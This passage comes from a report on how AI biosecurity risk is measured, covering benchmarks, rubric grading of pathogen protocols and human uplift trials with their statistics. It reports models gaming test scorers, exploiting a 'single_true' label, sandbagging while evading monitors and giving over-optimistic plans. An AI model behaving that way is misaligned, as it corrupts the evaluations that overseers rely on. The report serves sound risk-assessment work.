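In this example, a person with mediocre instructions who can recover from mistakes does better than a person with much more accurate instructions who can't. If the first person noticed only half the failures, the total would be about 59%. Evaluators give so much weight to troubleshooting because recovering from mistakes can matter more than having accurate instructions. A model that can recognise a failed step from a user's description and explain how to correct it may add more danger than one that writes a slightly better protocol.

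The steps in real procedures are not independent, as the calculation assumes. A step that failed because the instruction was wrong will fail again if the person repeats it, so a second try has a 95% chance of success only if the first failed through bad luck or someone has fixed the cause. Failures may also share a cause, such as a badly prepared solution that ruins everything made from it. If one hidden cause decided the outcome of every step, all the steps would succeed or fail together, so the chance of completing every step without a failure would be 95% rather than 36%, but retrying would no longer help. A mistake at step three may also go unnoticed until step twenty, and the person may then have to start again, if enough material is left.

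The steps also differ in difficulty, which isn't reflected in the calculation. With nineteen steps at 99% and one at 30%, the total is about 25%, and most improvements to the nineteen easy steps would add little. OpenAI observed in June 2026 that one unreliable step can limit the success of a whole project. An average score over hundreds of questions can hide such a step, since a model may do well on average and still fail at the one task that an attacker can't avoid.

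### Grading long answers

Short questions test steps one at a time, so some evaluators ask for the whole plan. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks that require a model to design a workflow for acquiring a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols for it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on these tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. A year earlier, the company reported Claude Opus 4.5's results as the best of five attempts. Taking the best attempt is a reasonable way to look for the limit of a model's ability, but a real user with five different plans would have no answer key to show which was best.

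Partial credit is another difficulty with long answers. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a marking scheme for Anthropic that awards points for a virology protocol and separately counts up to 18 critical failures. The scheme is designed so that even one critical failure would probably make the protocol unworkable. Biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 produced protocols that averaged 67% of the points and 5.8 critical failures, so a typical protocol in this group would probably have failed despite its score. A skilled person might repair some of the faults in the lab, but Anthropic warned that even a protocol that looks right on paper may be a poor guide to what happens when someone carries it out.

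Specialists can also judge the plan as a whole. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts in biological and chemical defence develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate their feasibility. The scale runs from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes. The experts found most scenarios largely feasible, but they had guided the model while it wrote them, so the ratings partly reflect the experts' skill.

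The reviewers' notes are in some ways more useful than their ratings. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, guessed figures for yield and dose, and exaggerated claims about what a design could achieve. The model tended to give optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until challenged, then readily revised its plans. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors than other users.

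Experts do not always agree, however. Two of the chemists who tested the model rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0, meaning nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. An average of these scores would not reflect any of the three chemists' judgments.

### From a toxic molecule to a weapon

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) shows how far a hazardous design can be from working instructions. It describes an experiment with software that the researchers' company used to look for new medicines. The software proposed molecules and scored them with models that predicted their properties, normally avoiding those likely to be poisonous. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the team made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules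 that met the team's chosen score. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

The 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic. The team did not make any of them or check whether a chemist could. A toxicity model can be wrong, especially about molecules unlike those it was trained on, and a molecule in a database may be unstable or impossible to make. Someone who wanted to use one would still need a way to make it, the ingredients, the skill to handle it without being poisoned, and a means of delivering it. In the twenty-step example, this is like having thousands of options for the first step but no help with the other nineteen.

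The study was still a reasonable warning. Urbina and colleagues pointed out that other software can suggest ways to make a molecule and that many companies make chemicals to order, so the remaining steps might not stop everyone. Language models could make the process even easier by helping with several of those steps. But an evaluator would have to test a model on each step, because its ability to name a poison is not evidence that it can help someone make one.

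OpenAI had a related problem with a test in which models designed DNA sequences to bind certain proteins. A separate program predicted how well each design would bind, and no laboratory checked the predictions. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because a model could raise its score by imitating the program's mistakes.

### What a high score leaves open

A model may score highly because it has already seen the answers, since tests such as ProtocolQA use published protocols that may be in its training text. Models that can browse the web during a test might also look the answers up. In its tests of the gpt-oss models, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag signs of cheating, and had people review every flagged case. Keeping the questions private, as with TroubleshootingBench, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In a protein test where exactly one of five candidates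 was right, some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred that there was only one right answer because a label in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true". The final version scored zero on that test, so the clue did not inflate the published result.

The wording of a question can also hint at its answer. SecureBio wrote a second version of the VCT that is harder to pass by using such hints. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which is good evidence that its result reflects some real knowledge of virology.

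Saturation is harder to fix. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them or measures further progress. OpenAI suspects that its multiple-choice set is saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be getting there. It is considering retiring both, though it still listed TroubleshootingBench among its tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026. METR estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, while models beat most such tests within months.

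These tests were most useful when a model scored low, because that was a reason to think it safe. Scoring above the experts' scores doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and once nearly every model does so, the result gives developers little help in choosing between them. Even Meta's Code World Model, built for programming, roughly matched the expert baseline on the VCT, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

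Developers have responded with tasks that are closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers tend to leave out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. Evaluators should learn more about practical skill from these tests, though a simulation can include only the failures its designers thought of.

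Low scores have also become less reassuring, because a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. This is evidence that it can hide an ability, but not that it did so in the biology tests. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse, but Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the dangerous or dual-use tasks. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

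All of these question sets also leave out the person who would have to use the answer. The description of a failed experiment in TroubleshootingBench comes from a scientist who knows what went wrong and which details matter. A beginner might not notice the failure, or might describe it too vaguely for any expert to diagnose. METR reports that 40% of participants in a laboratory trial with beginners never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have given the model more information than their descriptions did.

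## Measuring whether a model improves people's plans

An uplift trial tests a person and a model together. In the simplest kind, participants only write plans. Evaluators randomly assign participants to two groups, one with only the internet and one with the internet and a model. Everyone gets the same task, such as planning how to acquire a dangerous pathogen. Specialists then score the plans against a rubric, a list of the points a sound plan would contain, without knowing which group wrote which plan. The difference between the groups' average scores is the model's uplift on that task.

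Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more able or more determined than those who don't. Both groups get the internet because an attacker already has it. The laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared the same two conditions, but its participants did physical work instead of writing plans.

Participants know whether they have a model, so the groups can't be hidden from everyone. Graders may also be able to guess which answers had a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that such answers were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. A grader who recognises that style might reward it for looking thorough or mark it down out of suspicion.

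### Setting up the comparison

A trial with beginners tests whether a model lets more people attempt something dangerous, while a trial with trained biologists tests how much more it lets people do when they already have some of the skills. Anthropic's recent trials used biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence. They have more expertise than the science graduates in the CB-1 threshold and less than the rare specialists in CB-2. None of these participants has an attacker's motives. Most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had less reason to cheat but also less reason to persist.

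A trial's time limit can raise or lower the uplift it measures. A short trial may exaggerate uplift, because a model condenses days of reading into minutes and the internet-only group has no chance to catch up. A longer trial gives the model's users more time to question it and improve their plans. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best answers every half hour and found that scores with a model rose over time on most tests, while scores without one hardly changed. This suggests that the internet-only group doesn't catch up within a working day, but an attacker might have months, and no trial has run that long.

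Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave the model's refusals on. A trial with refusals on measures the product as the public can use it, while a trial with them off measures what the model could contribute if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. A low score with refusals on could mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or only that it refused to help. Anthropic therefore uses helpful-only versions, but it suspects that the over-optimism its reviewers found in Claude Mythos 5.1 may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one.

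Finally, someone has to decide in advance what score would count as dangerous. The ratio of the model-assisted group's average score to the control group's is a poor threshold on its own because it depends so much on the control group. If people with only the internet average 25%, even perfect plans give a ratio of just four, but if they average 2%, plans that score 20% and are still mostly wrong could give a ratio of ten. Anthropic has used two other kinds of threshold. For a virology protocol, it looks at the average number of fatal errors in the model-assisted group. For plans with catastrophic potential, one participant's plan is enough to cross the threshold if graders judge it both credible and substantially due to the model. The second condition is needed because a strong biologist might have written a workable plan without help.

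### The first trials

RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the earliest trials in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 36 people plan a biological attack in teams of three, for up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two models. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plans had flaws serious enough to make success very unlikely.

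The study's 36 people formed only 12 teams, divided among three conditions, which was too few to rule out a moderate effect. The participants also used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. RAND's result is good evidence that the models of 2023 didn't turn ordinary teams into competent planners, but it provides little evidence about smaller gains.

OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), involved 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology. It used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that these differences were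 not statistically significant.

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Suppose OpenAI split the 50 experts evenly and individual scores typically varied by about two points around the average. The groups' averages would then have to differ by more than about 1.1 points to pass the usual 5% test, so a real gain of 0.88 would usually go undetected. OpenAI also measured several outcomes and corrected for this, since a researcher who runs ten separate tests has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. With ten tests, the standard correction would raise the threshold in this example to about 1.7 points.

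The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's correction was too strict and that its results were more worrying than the company suggested. He had a point about the strictness, given the purpose of the test. Strict corrections help scientists avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but they also make real effects easier to miss, which a safety evaluator has at least as much reason to fear. The trial doesn't prove that GPT-4 helped, but it doesn't rule that out either. Even if the gain was real, at less than one point in ten it would be modest.

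### Novices with several models

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, ran a broader trial with the models of mid-2025. Participants could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They worked on eight sets of tasks, among them the VCT and LAB-Bench. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a virology design task.

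Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and long virology tasks, each either with models or without them. The written results therefore depend on the habits of only ten people, although alternating allows each person's work with models to be compared with their own work without them.

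The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Strictly speaking, this is a ratio of odds. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An accuracy of 5% gives odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues' adjusted figures are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The gain is large, but the assisted novices still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

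Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT, scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on a similar test about human pathogens they rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. Scores rose most on one of three coding tasks, from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another coding task, both groups scored zero.

Four of the sets had scores from experts working with the internet but no model, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the VCT and 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens, but trailed by 25.3% to 32.5% on general molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the experts would probably have done better with equal time. But many attackers would have plenty of time, so a slow answer that matches an expert's quick one may still be useful to them.

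The long virology task was the exception. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone doing this task received the paper it was built around. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model, because participants no longer had to find the right source. That would fit Bostrom's attention hazard, in which narrowing a search helps an attacker even when the answer is public. The evidence is weak, because only about 15 people did the task and their instructions accidentally left out a required part.

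The models' safeguards apparently hindered participants very little. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But this figure comes from a program that classified participants' written comments, so it includes people who didn't mention the subject. The program also classified comments from 22% of participants in the condition without models as being about model refusals, which suggests its categories were loose. The figure also reflects only the safeguards of mid-2025.

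### Why a model alone often does better

On several tests, people using a model did worse than the model by itself, even though they could have copied its answer.

| Test | Novices using models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best) |

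A user can lower a model's score by throwing out correct answers. Suppose the model is right with probability $m$, the user discards a right answer with probability $d$, and the user manages to correct a wrong one with probability $c$. Together they are right with probability

$$m(1-d) + (1-m)c$$

If the model is right half the time, the user improves on it only by correcting wrong answers at a higher rate than they discard right ones. A novice can rarely do that. If the user discards 30% of right answers ($d$) and corrects 5% of wrong ones ($c$), the pair scores 37.5%, well below the model's 50%. If the model is right only a tenth of the time, there are few right answers to discard, so $c$ only has to be more than a ninth of $d$. This may be why people improved on the models in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. But some participants found questions from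 that exam online, so their lead may partly come from leaked answers.

The participants' behaviour supports this explanation. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking a source is normally good practice, but it doesn't help much when the checker has far less knowledge than the source provides. Participants couldn't rely on their own confidence either, since those with models were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely confident.

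Users may also have asked for the wrong kinds of help. They most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful kinds, and only 12% named error detection. But Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that correcting major errors explained more of the gain. If someone asks a model to explain a concept and then answers alone, the model can't correct mistakes in the answer.

Because of this gap, a trial's result depends on how people used models at the time. The same model could improve plans more a year later if users learn to rely on it sensibly, or if software gives it the whole task without waiting for the user to ask. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate should therefore also test the model alone and use the higher of the two results.

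### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published the longest series of planning trials. In May 2025, it tested Claude Opus 4 by comparing groups of eight to ten contractors, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. People with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for stronger protections, and released the model with those protections. The Future of Life Institute, which compares AI companies' safety practices, listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed.

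Anthropic then moved to harder tasks and more qualified people. Biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as a control group when writing a protocol to reconstruct a virus. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Participants had 16 hours, and graders used a 96-point rubric that again counted up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic also had the model do the task five times on its own.

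| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's threshold for concern | | below 1.8 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. One report gives average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, where 1 is a perfect protocol. Anthropic's system card charts the results but doesn't state these averages in its text. *Section 2*, a summary of the card, gives the lowest average in the chart as 0.27, for a control group, and the highest as 0.68, for the model alone. The chart also covers the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, so the 0.37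 and 0.27 may come from different trials. The model clearly improved the protocols, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the sources don't clearly agree and the control group had only six people.

None of the biologists produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures, and all but two of the protocols had at least four. The comparison between Claude models is also rough. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, its predecessor, perhaps by chance or perhaps because its users had three days to fit in their 16 hours while the Opus 4.5 group had four. Users added little in this trial too, since protocols the model wrote alone scored at or above the middle of the range for people using it.

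In a second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and thought the results were similar to those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without objecting. Biodefence specialists who worked with the same model, however, reached largely feasible scenarios. The biologists apparently couldn't tell a workable approach from an unworkable one, and the model didn't do it for them.

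In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a defensive task, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. It paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each team 16 hours. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists, so this is one of the more worrying results in the series. But it comes from only five teams, and the specialists still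 noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed.

A separate group of scientifically trained Anthropic fellows used the same model to try to design a harmful agent. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the laboratory protocols and logistics. However, the fellows reported that the model challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones. Graders had found these abilities lacking in Mythos Preview.

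The November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are similarly mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as reporting that no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

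Estimates like these are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because nobody did the work without the model, and people who have just spent two days relying on a tool may overrate how much they needed it. Randomly assigning some participants to an internet-only group would settle how much the model helped, though recruiting enough qualified biologists is expensive. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. But he wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have put the model above it, and he doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

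### When a better plan still fails

A single critical failure ruins a protocol, so a protocol that scores 90 of the 96 points but has one critical failure would not produce the virus, while a protocol that scores 70 and has no critical failures might. A model that makes everyone's protocols more detailed could therefore raise the average score considerably even if none of them would work.

The number of critical failures is more informative, and small changes in it can matter a great deal. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 18 failures occurs independently and with equal probability. An average of 4.3 failures means a probability of about 0.24 for each, so the chance of a protocol with none is

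$$(1 - 0.24)^{18} \approx 0.007$$

or less than one in a hundred. At the Opus 4.5 average of 5.6 it would be about one in a thousand, so a fairly modest drop in errors makes a clean protocol around six times as likely. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 failures, the chance is about 15%, or roughly one protocol in seven. By the time the average user reaches the threshold, some users would probably already have a protocol without critical failures, which is a good reason to look at the best plans as well as the average.

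Real errors aren't independent, and some people make far fewer than others. The experts who graded the Mythos Preview plans also spotted the technical gaps on inspection, so an attacker with a similarly skilled colleague might find and fix some of them.

Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the physical work. In the case of its virology trial, Anthropic describes that work as difficult even for experts.

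## Measuring whether a model helps beginners in the laboratory

A planning trial shows whether a model improves the plans people write, but its graders can only estimate whether anyone could carry them out. Testing that requires a laboratory, harmless materials and weeks of the participants' time. Few researchers have run such a test, and only one published trial is large enough to give useful numbers.

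### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biologists expect beginners to fail even with a good plan, because so much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for SecureBio, distinguishes several kinds. Muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, is hard to put into words. Expert judgement can often be explained, but nobody has written it down. Other knowledge is spread across a team whose members each know only part of the work.

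Historians of weapons programmes have made the strongest case that hands-on knowledge matters. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the Soviet programme and others to argue that documents and materials were seldom enough. Scientists who moved a process to a new site could struggle to make it work, even with the original papers and help from experienced colleagues. A written procedure leaves out whatever its writers do without noticing, and it is written for the equipment and conditions of their own laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo fits this account, since it had money and trained scientists but still failed with biological weapons.

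Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They conclude that what such a project needs to succeed can be put into words, so a language model can supply it. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and judged the instructions accurate. They believe models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

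Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The Norwegian is one man who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. He also worked with chemicals, which, unlike living organisms, can't die from bad handling. The conversations with models are evidence that a model can write accurate instructions, but a beginner might still fail to follow them. The historians mostly studied governments that wanted large quantities of a reliable weapon. Someone with a smaller aim might need fewer of the difficult skills.

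Jia and colleagues estimate how long different laboratory skills take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Running a whole protocol in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which huge numbers of people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter the iGEM competition each year. These figures are good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those students had teachers, so the figures are much weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone from a screen.

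### An eight-week trial

A non-profit called Active Site ran the large trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

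The participants began with a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to join pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus. The final task was to measure an amount of RNA. The core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site kept the core tasks separate and used low-risk materials so that nobody could make anything dangerous.

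Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a protocol, work out how the equipment worked, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody could email an expert or post a question on a forum. The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

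Four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks. Some summaries of the trial wrongly say that nobody finished. The success rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers. The last column divides the first rate by the second, so a figure above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

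| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

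The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value that represents no effect. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which just missed the usual 5% significance threshold (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead in growing cells was statistically significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it leaves out people who dropped out, possibly for reasons related to whether they had a model. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

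### What nine completions can show

Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead on the main measure. It would have needed 13 successes against the other group's five to pass the 5% test that Hong and colleagues had chosen, so "no significant difference" means only that it did not have a very large lead.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models doubled a beginner's odds of completing the core tasks, the share who finish would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If models tripled the odds, the chance of detecting the effect would still be only about 75%.

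The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, a gap of 21.6 percentage points. The results make a gap that large very unlikely, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had no dramatic effect on beginners, but it is poor evidence about whether they had a moderate one.

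Outside forecasters had also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would finish without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They greatly underestimated how hard beginners would find it.

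Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range, which runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times the original rate. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned one.

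The intermediate steps show the same pattern. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because each step of a task requires completing the earlier ones, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. Still, models seem to have helped people get started, and with more than eight weeks some of them might have finished.

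Success was also concentrated in a few people. If doing well at one core task had nothing to do with doing well at the others, the chance of completing all three without a model would have been about

$$0.553 \times 0.184 \times 0.118 \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2%, but 6.6% of that group managed it. Part of the reason is that only people with living cells could start on the virus. Part of it is probably ability, since those who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, while prior experience of biology made no clear difference. An average effect says little about what a model does for the ablest beginners, who are the ones most likely to finish.

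### Poor hands or poor advice

The tasks that depend most on tacit knowledge were not always the hardest for participants. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether the cells look healthy, and scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half the participants managed it without a model or a teacher. Fewer than one in five succeeded at joining DNA, although much of that task is reading sequences and choosing the right pieces at a computer.

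The models should have been most useful for that computer work, but they did it badly. Participants with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Beginners couldn't recognize these errors before the experiment failed, and often couldn't recognize them afterward either.

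*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a joint project by SecureBio and RAND that reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials for joining DNA, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people requested several pieces of DNA at once and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

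Twelve successes among 56 people suggest that about four in five failed at the bench, but 12 among 29 is a bench success rate of 41%. If all 60 people had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That figure is optimistic, because the people who spotted the right combination may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues imply the same reservation when they say that the rate could be "as high as" 41%.

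They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. If so, a new trial might well find more uplift. But this tested only the models' advice, and no new beginners have tried to act on it. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change from a repeat in 2026. Their median prediction was that 7% of the group with models would finish.

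Participants' own opinions give some support to the historians. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like better than text can. The ranking puts models at a slight disadvantage, because participants could divide their time among several of them, and they used models more than any one website. Even so, participants with access to models became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping. People in the other group, who could not test models for themselves, grew more convinced that a model would have helped them.

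Participants' use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, but neither the amount of use nor the number of images uploaded predicted who would succeed at growing cells. One explanation is that heavy users were often the people who were struggling. Another is that beginners didn't know what to ask, which would also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found such large gains on written questions, where someone else had already stated the problem.

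The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home, and couldn't ask a person for help. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, accepts that such experiments might understate or overstate how much models help people outside them.

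METR also points out that the evidence goes out of date quickly, since developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for eight weeks of laboratory work. METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. This trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, but it took four people's full attention for more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. The proposal makes most sense for hosted models, because their developers can still tighten safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result.

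### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab took part. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over about three days, the participants had to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein, the precursor of insulin.

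On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would give the model's group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the group without it, but its own counts for that group, one on the first attempt and one more on the second, add up to two.

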